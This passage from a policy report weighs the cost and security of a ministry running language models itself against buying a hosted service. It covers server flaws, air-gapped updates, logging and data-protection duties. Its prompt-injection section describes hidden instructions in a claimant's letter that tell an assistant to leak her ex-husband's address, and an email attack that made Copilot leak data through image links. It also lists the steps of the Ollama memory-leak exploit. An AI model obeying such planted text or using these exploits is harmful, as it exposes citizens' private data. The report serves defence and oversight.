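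Wages affect these figures more than hardware costs do. With four engineers instead of two, the break-even point against Fable 5.2 rises to about 3,500 staff. Halving the price of the cards would lower it by fewer than 300 staff.

Scaleway can charge so little because customers with different working hours share its machines, whereas a ministry's staff work roughly the same hours. In the example, requests average 0.7 a second over the year, including nights and weekends, and reach 5.6 a second in the busiest hour. Even machines sized exactly for that hour would therefore use only an eighth of their capacity on average.

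Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured what this does to the cost. On a rented H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model, a million written tokens cost:

| Requests a second | Cost per million written tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 |
| 5 | $1.54 |
| 10 | $0.79 |
| 25 | $0.37 |
| 100 | $0.31 |

Most public cost calculators assume a card that is always busy or ask the user to guess how busy it will be, according to Patil, an independent researcher. At one request a second, assuming a fully busy card understates this model's cost by a factor of 24. A service with people waiting also can't run at the cheapest end of the range, because the typical wait for a first word was 2.6 seconds at 100 requests a second. Patil used random text and switched off the reuse of repeated passages, so a real office would pay somewhat less per token, but its cost would still vary with load in the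 same way.

A ministry can avoid some of this waste by renting. Scaleway charges for dedicated cards by the hour, so a ministry that rented them for only ten hours each working day would pay about €29,000 a year instead of €117,000. It would have to rely on cards being available again every morning. A ministry with its own servers can use them overnight for work that can wait, such as scanning archives, at almost no extra cost. Hosted providers also offer discounts for less urgent work. Scaleway takes 50% off requests sent in batches, and OpenAI takes 30 to 40% off for some models if the customer can wait two to eight hours.

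### What the published studies assumed

Studies of the same question disagree widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about speed and use. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss-120b on two A100 cards would pay for itself in 3.9 months against Claude 4 Opus and in 30.9 months against GPT-5. The largest open model in the study would take up to 69 months. The study counted the cards and electricity but not staff, maintenance or the rest of the server, and assumed that the cards run at full capacity during office hours.

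Two other assumptions affect the payback period in opposite directions. The study's formula treats two thirds of all tokens as output, which hosted services charge more for. In the ministry's example only a fifth are output, which lengthens the payback period against GPT-5 from 31 months to about 75. But the study also assumed that the two cards generate 220 tokens a second. In a vendor's benchmark, *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025), the same pair reached 1,674 with short prompts, which would cut the payback period to less than a seventh if the cards were kept busy.

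Olympio and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic result in October 2026. They calculated that an A100 machine rented for $2,241 a month would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to break even with a hosted price of $0.60 per million tokens, and 14.9 billion at $0.15. They estimated that it could really process only 288 million, so price alone could not justify renting it.

That capacity looks too low. In the same tests, 200 simultaneous users each received more than 20 tokens a second, or over 4,000 a second in total. At the 70% use assumed in the study, that is about 7.5 billion tokens a month. With this higher capacity, the machine would break even at $0.60 if it were busy about a third of the time, counting nights, but it would still never break even at $0.15. The study's conclusion holds for an office whose machines are busy an eighth of the time, though for a different reason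 from the one given.

Hardware takes longest to pay for itself in small offices. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that a desktop card costing a few thousand euros takes 8,772 days, or 24 years, to do so at a million tokens a day, which is the work of 20 officials in the ministry's example. At 30 million tokens a day, the same card would need about ten months. Searching documents lengthens the wait 5 to 30 times because the model has to read much more text.

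Krenn and colleagues are more optimistic about a local document-search system for an Austrian authority. They estimate €40,000 to €150,000 for hardware and say it often pays for itself in 12 to 24 months, though they recommend a European cloud for prototypes and small teams. They list seven kinds of specialist the system needs, from a search engineer to a security manager. An authority that already employs these people could well recover its costs that quickly if the alternative is an expensive model, but one that has to hire them for a single application probably won't.

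### Prices that move

These calculations soon go out of date. Anthropic cut its prices by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Lu and colleagues warn that prices can also rise, because a supplier may end an introductory rate once a department has built its work around the service.

Renting cards has not become cheaper either. In the *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), the median hourly price of the newest cards rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of cards from the H100's generation rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The offers behind these medians change from month to month, but a ministry that waits for cheaper cards may not find them.

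Buying protects the ministry against such increases but risks leaving it with outdated equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* puts the newer B200 at 44,489 tokens a second, more than the ministry's four H100s produce together. This gives a commercial provider a reason to replace cards early, but a ministry that uses a fraction of its capacity gains little from faster cards. It can keep the old ones until they break, lose security updates or no longer have enough memory for the model it wants.

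### Sharing machines between ministries

Ten ministries of the same size would pay about €3.1 million a year for ten separate installations. If they shared sixteen servers at two sites and eight engineers, the bill on the same assumptions would be about €1.7 million, or €174,000 each. Four fifths of the saving comes from needing fewer staff. Sharing would save more on hardware if the ministries were busy at different times, as a tax office is in spring. Germany's platform from Telekom and SAP should benefit from this, since it is open to all levels of government.

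Even with sharing, each ministry would pay roughly €160,000 a year, far more than Scaleway's €13,000. In return, no company would read its prompts, and it would have a say in how long a model version stays in use.

On 2 December 2026 the British government announced a £2 million contract with Doubleword, a company founded by researchers from University College London and Oxford. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Doubleword will give government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output, and had already tripled efficiency on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. The contract is part of a £180 million programme that makes government an early customer of British AI companies, which keep the rights to what they develop.

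The announcement does not give the current cost of a unit. For the ministry with its own two servers, halving the cost of hardware and power would save less than €50,000 of the €307,000 bill, because most of it is wages, space and repairs. On a platform that serves a whole government, the machines would make up a larger share of the bill, so the saving would be proportionally larger.

Anyone using such a platform should ask how long it will keep each model. On 30 October Doubleword shut down gpt-oss-120b on its own commercial service and advised customers to move to a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, or to Google's Gemma 4 if they needed an American one. Because the weights were open, customers could keep using gpt-oss-120b, but only if they had a copy and somewhere to run it.

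### Why agents change the sum

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. At each step, it reads everything it has gathered so far. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, and the agent reads 30,000 tokens and writes 500 at each step, for a total of 1.2 million tokens read and 20,000 written. If each of the 5,000 officials gave an agent one such task a day, the ministry's model would read 1.3 trillion tokens a year, 30 times as many as before.

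With Claude Fable 5.2 this would cost about $11.4 million at the full price. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text the model has recently processed, so if 95% of the input were repeated text, the cost would fall to about $1.7 million, excluding any storage charges. Using gpt-oss-120b through Scaleway would cost about €211,000.

The ministry's eight cards could just about handle the work if the agents ran day and night on working days, and would need much less time if the software reused its processing of repeated text. For this work, the ministry's own servers would cost €307,000, about one and a half times as much as the same model from Scaleway. For short requests, they cost 23 times as much as Scaleway. Heavier use would make owning the servers cheaper.

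Open models are weakest at long tasks with many steps. The ministry could end up with cheap machines running agents that fail more often, and an agent that has to start again uses tokens on the same work twice. The ministry should measure the cost per finished task, including the time officials spend correcting the results.

### When cost does not decide

For the welfare summariser alone, processing 20,000 files a year, each about 4,000 tokens long, would cost roughly €18 with gpt-oss-120b from Scaleway and €900 with Fable 5.2, so savings on tokens could not pay for a server. If the ministry wants these files in a government data centre, its reasons are legal and political, and it should state them as such in the budget request. If a European-owned provider satisfies the ministry's data protection officer, buying by the token is much cheaper.

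If the security authority accepts only accredited military machines for the logistics reports, the hosted prices are irrelevant and the defence ministry has to find the smallest installation that can handle the work. A headquarters of 200 people with the same habits would need about 110 written tokens a second in its busiest hour, and one card can supply many times that. A model that needs only one card also leaves more money for the spare server that these reports need at a distant site.

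## Running a local model securely and lawfully

The two engineers in the budget for the ministry's own servers would take over work that a hosted provider otherwise does. They would have to install fixes for the software that runs the model, control who can reach it, watch for intruders and, if the machines are air-gapped, carry in every update. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guide by the NSA and other security agencies in America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, covers this work for organisations that run models other people have built. It recommends making one person accountable for the security of both the AI system and the whole organisation. Often nobody has that role when an innovation team has set up a chatbot on a spare server.

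### Unpatched and exposed model servers

To use a model's weights, the ministry needs a serving program that loads them, accepts requests over the network and returns answers. Data centres often use vLLM, while Ollama is popular because one person can install it in minutes. Both had serious flaws in 2026.

The vLLM flaw became public on 2 February. When someone sent the server a broken image, the error message included an address in the server's memory. According to *CVE-2026-22778*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), this cut the number of guesses an attacker needed to find the right place in memory from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then use another flaw, known since 2025, in the software that decodes images and video to run programs on the server. The security company Orca Security rated the vLLM flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and knew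 of no confirmed attacks when it wrote. Servers that process video were most at risk, so a ministry that needs only text should switch off the other functions.

Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the flaw, but many organisations get vLLM inside a packaged product and have to wait for the packager to update it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists several Red Hat AI products as affected and offers no adequate workaround. Red Hat was still adding fix notices to the entry on 29 June, almost five months later. A ministry with a support contract may therefore be exposed for longer than one whose engineers install vLLM directly, though the second has to do its own testing.

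The Ollama flaw let strangers read other people's conversations. The security company that found it explained the attack in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026):

1. The attacker uploads a model file that claims to contain more data than it does.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to convert the file. Ollama reads past the end of the real data into memory that may hold other users' prompts, chats and passwords, and copies what it finds into the new model.
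3. The attacker tells Ollama to send the new model to a server of the attacker's choice.

None of these steps required a login. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections would have stopped an attacker on the internet from completing the last step, but a colleague on the same office network could still have sent the file to his own computer.

An ordinary installation of Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, although Cyera describes network access as the default. The version packaged for containers, a common way of distributing software, does accept requests from the network. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 Ollama servers reachable from the internet in 130 countries, and Cyera later put the number at about 300,000. Many probably belong to hobbyists. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS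 count could also call tools, so a stranger might be able to do more with them than generate text.

An access key may not protect every address on a model server. On 9 November 2026, Chaudary (2026) tested vLLM 0.33.0 with an access key set, as described in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*. The server rejected requests without the key at the usual chat address but answered them at another. He closed the gap by putting a web server in front that forwards only requests to a short list of addresses. This was one developer's test of one version, but a ministry can repeat it in a few minutes.

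The gateway that lets a ministry swap models also needs protection, because it often holds the passwords for all of them. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) examined about 3,000 internet-facing installations of LiteLLM, the most popular open-source gateway. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Shriki's team at the security company Wiz also searched LiteLLM's code with an AI programming tool and found flaws that could give an attacker full control of the server. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported two more flaws in October. Attackers are already trying to exploit such flaws, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoy servers recorded credential theft, command execution and secret cryptocurrency mining.

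Cryptocurrency mining is the easiest of these to notice, because the graphics cards are busy at night when no official is working. Unexplained outgoing traffic or a model file that nobody remembers creating should also raise an alarm. An attacker who copies a few prompts from the server's memory may leave hardly any trace. Installing security updates promptly, requiring every user to log in and filtering traffic in both directions with a firewall stop most opportunistic attacks, but they don't stop an attacker who uses an unreported flaw or an administrator's stolen password.

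### Carrying updates across an air gap

On an air-gapped network, the staff have to fetch each fix themselves. The Universities of the Bundeswehr Hamburg and Munich recommend that the German armed forces set up fixed procedures for updating without an internet connection, along with continuous monitoring and a full record of the software in use. For the logistics system, a procedure could go like this:

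1. An engineer downloads the update on a connected machine and checks the supplier's digital signature and the file's fingerprint.
2. Staff scan the file for malicious code and install it on an isolated test system.
3. They run the ministry's own test files and compare the results with those of the old version.
4. A second person approves the update, and someone carries it across on a disc that can be written only once.
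5. Engineers install it and keep the old version, so that they can return to it the same day.

New models should take the same route. In June 2026 vLLM's developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious model run an attacker's code while vLLM was loading it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), the security check was written as a type of statement that the programming language Python skips in optimised mode. The NSA guide tells organisations not to run imported models in their normal environment right away. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes similar advice to quarantine and test data from outside.

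These checks confirm who made an update, so they fail if an attacker has compromised the supplier. In 2020 Russian intelligence planted code in an update from the American software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it because it carried a valid signature. The procedure also takes time, during which the server keeps its known flaws. The delay is usually tolerable on an isolated network, but a report from outside may contain a malicious image that could exploit an unfixed flaw in the server's image decoder. Such an attack is harder because the attacker would not see the error messages.

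### Instructions hidden in documents

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there may never be a complete remedy for instructions like the line of white text in a claimant's letter. He compares the attack with SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases in which an attacker types a command into a form field. Programmers solved that problem because a database handles commands and data differently, so they could tell it never to treat the contents of a field as a command. A language model receives the official's instruction and the claimant's letter as one text, with no such separation, and predicts what comes next. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also says that there is "no single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues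 new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

Developers can reduce the risk by marking which part of the prompt is the letter, or by training the model to prioritise the official's instructions. David C is wary of any product that claims to stop the problem, and of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

One way to protect against instructions hidden in a text is to limit what the model can do. A useful rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more access than that person has. Suppose a ministry lets its assistant read a claimant's letter, search all the welfare files and draft a reply. A line hidden in the letter could tell the assistant to include her former husband's new address. If the software lets the assistant search only her own file while it handles her letter, it can't search his file for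 the address. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and its German counterpart, the BSI, also recommends limited access rights and human supervision of critical decisions.

An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers made public in June 2025, shows why outgoing connections matter too. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions for the model to put confidential text into the web address of an image. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could add the email to the prompt, and the model would follow the instructions. The employee's computer then requested the image, which sent the text to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. A local assistant prevents this kind of leak if its interface never loads anything from outside the organisation.

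None of these measures prevents a distorted summary. A caseworker may notice that the summary is oddly enthusiastic or contains a statement that isn't in the letter, but only if she opens the letter. Failed attempts by the model to use a tool or reach a forbidden file are another sign of an attack, and David C suggests monitoring them because attackers usually need several tries.

### Search results that ignore access rights

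The database used to search the ministry's files by meaning stores short passages from them, but the access rights on the original files do not automatically carry over. If the developer forgets to add them, a caseworker in one district who asks about "housing benefit after a divorce" may get a passage from her neighbour's file, which is held in another district. The answer looks normal, so the failure can go unnoticed for months.

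ANSSI's *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024) requires the system's answers to respect each user's access rights. Operators have to enforce those rights in the document store and the search database. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), a guide from the German data protection authorities, notes that administrators can give each role its own section of that database, but nobody can control which user gets which information from the model itself. Health records are therefore easier to protect in a searchable database than in a model trained on them.

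The search should run with the official's permissions and remove any passages the official may not read before they reach the model. Instructing the model to keep certain files confidential is not enough, since a clever question may get round the instruction. The ministry also has to update the database whenever it restricts a file or someone changes jobs.

This safeguard depends on accurate permissions in the original archive. Many offices have shared folders that everyone can open because nobody ever reviewed the permissions. Officials rarely found the sensitive files in them by browsing, but a search by meaning finds them in seconds. Permissions also don't stop a caseworker with proper access from looking up an acquaintance, and only a record of searches will reveal it.

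### Logs, citizens' requests and audits

Security staff want detailed logs. The NSA guide recommends recording inputs, outputs and errors, and David C suggests that organisations may need the full text of inputs and outputs. For the welfare job, such a log is a second copy of the most sensitive passages in the files, often stored where system administrators can read it and the access rules for claimants' files do not apply. The ministry usually discovers that it has kept the log too long through an embarrassment, such as a three-year-old prompt turning up in an unrelated investigation.

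The GDPR sets no number of days. It requires the ministry to delete personal data once it no longer needs them, so the ministry should set a period for each kind of record and be able to defend it. One workable scheme would be:

| Record | Why the ministry needs it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and answers | To investigate attacks and faulty summaries | 30 to 90 days |
| Who used the tool, when, on which file and with which model version | To find misuse and to answer auditors | 6 to 12 months |
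| The summary a caseworker relied on | To explain the decision if the claimant appeals | As long as the case file |
| Unused drafts and chats | No further purpose | A few days |

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, recommends keeping ordinary access logs for six months to a year. From December 2027 the AI Act will also require public bodies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Systems that assess whether people qualify for benefits are on the high-risk list. A tool that only prepares summaries may fall outside it, but the ministry should record why it thinks so.

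Deciding how long to keep full prompts is harder. In 2023, hackers linked to China read emails at the US State Department for about a month before its staff noticed unusual entries in their logs. Keeping prompts for 30 days would barely have covered that intrusion. Keeping them for 90 days would have been enough, but a thief could then steal three times as many.

Automatic deletion doesn't reach every copy, so old prompts may survive in backups, error reports and other departments' monitoring tools. The NSA guide recommends backups that nobody can change, especially for logs, because intruders often try to delete evidence of what they did. The ministry can reconcile such backups with the GDPR by giving each one an expiry date from the start. The logs also show how officials work, so staff representatives will want to agree on who may read them.

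When a claimant asks for her data, the ministry normally has one month to answer. According to the DSK guide, her rights cover her personal data in prompts, answers, source documents and the search database. The ministry therefore needs a case number on every summary and log entry, or its staff will have to search millions of lines for a common surname. Staff must also remove other people's data, such as her neighbour's, before sending her the copy.

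If a claimant has her recorded income corrected, staff must change the source file, convert its passages again and delete the old summary, or the assistant will go on repeating the wrong figure. The guide describes all this as feasible for the documents and the database, but describes the problem of claimants' rights over data inside the model as largely unsolved. A ministry that has never trained the model on its files can at least tell her that it did not put her data there.

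The ministry should keep enough information for auditors to reconstruct any particular answer. For each summary, that means the model version, the standing instructions, the passages the search supplied and a note of whether the caseworker changed the text. The ministry should also log every administrator's actions where that administrator can't edit the record.

### Whether a large provider would defend the data better

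Microsoft and Anthropic employ far more security specialists than a ministry can. In January 2025 Britain's National Audit Office reported that one in three cybersecurity posts in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Outside assessors had found significant gaps in 58 critical government systems.

The July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, allow a fairly direct comparison between self-hosted and cloud software. Attackers broke into more than 400 systems that organisations ran on their own servers. One victim was the agency that looks after the American nuclear arsenal. Microsoft's first fix had been incomplete, so even administrators who had installed it were exposed. The version that Microsoft runs in its own cloud was unaffected.

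But large providers also attract more skilled attackers, and one breach can expose many customers. In 2023, hackers used a Microsoft signing key to break into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the State Department. A US government review board called the intrusion preventable.

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no conversations, source code or model weights, eSecurity Planet reported that month. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its rules for security researchers, which Cathedral denied. An affected ministry's prompts would have stayed secret, but criminals could have used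 the contact details to send its staff convincing fake messages. The case is also some evidence that Anthropic keeps customers' conversations well apart from its office systems, and many ministries could not claim the same separation in their own systems.

A provider is probably safer for a service that officials reach over the internet and one or two engineers maintain. The case for a provider is weaker when the model runs on an isolated network. The welfare files and logistics reports are already on government machines, and an intruder who reaches those machines can usually steal the files without touching the model. Sending them to a provider adds another place where they could leak. A local model adds less risk, provided its search database doesn't gather files that the ministry used to keep apart. The welfare files also need a security team on duty at night, which is another reason to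 share machines.

### When officials prefer the public chatbot

A secure local tool can't protect files that staff paste into ChatGPT on their phones because they find the local tool too slow or not capable enough. Even people who know the rules put sensitive files into public chatbots. Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. None was classified. The uploads triggered automatic alarms, and his department examined whether they had done any harm. The department had its own chatbot and blocked ChatGPT for most staff, but he had obtained a special exception. CISA said his use had been short and limited.

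Figures on unapproved AI use by officials are scarce. A survey of 938 British teachers, health workers, social workers and emergency staff, published by Bright and colleagues in 2024, found that 22% used generative AI, with or without approval, and only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance on it. Microsoft reported in October 2025 that 71% of British employees had used unapproved AI tools at work and that 51% did so every week. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, and its survey covered employees in general, so the share among officials could be quite different.

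ANSSI wants organisations to forbid sending sensitive data to public tools. Blocking the websites and scanning uploads, as Gottumukkala's department did, helps enforce this rule on office computers, but neither works on private phones. Giving staff a contracted hosted model for the leaflet and other public material would remove one reason to break the rule. The ministry should also survey staff anonymously about which tools they use, since a drop in use of the local tool may mean they have switched to others.

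### A checklist for an existing system

An official, auditor or member of parliament judging a system already in use can learn most from small demonstrations, because policy documents describe only what should happen.

| Question | Convincing evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly did staff install the last urgent fix? | The date the fix came out and the date they installed it | Nobody knows which version is running |
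| Can an ordinary office laptop reach the model server without a login? | An attempt on every address the server offers, with every one refused | The server answers on any of them |
| Which outside addresses can the server contact? | A short list, or none for restricted data | "Whatever it needs" |
| What can the model do besides write text? | A list of tools, with human approval for anything that sends or changes data | Access to email and all files at once |
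| What happened in the last test with hidden instructions? | Counts of successes and failures | "Our filter stops that" |
| Do two officials with different rights get different search results? | The same question typed from both accounts | Identical passages |
| How soon does a withdrawn permission take effect in the search? | A live trial with a test account | Only when someone rebuilds the database |
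| What is the oldest full prompt in the logs and backups? | A date that matches the written policy | A date from the pilot project |
| Can staff find everything about one invented claimant? | Files, summaries, search passages and log entries within a day | A search by surname |
| Which model produced a given summary six months ago? | A version number and the passages it used | A guess |
| Who responds to an alarm on a Saturday night? | A name, a telephone number and the date of the last drill | An unattended mailbox |
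| When did outsiders last try to break in? | Their report and the repairs that followed | Never, because the system is "internal" |
| Which tools do staff really use? | Usage figures and an anonymous survey | Only the number of accounts |
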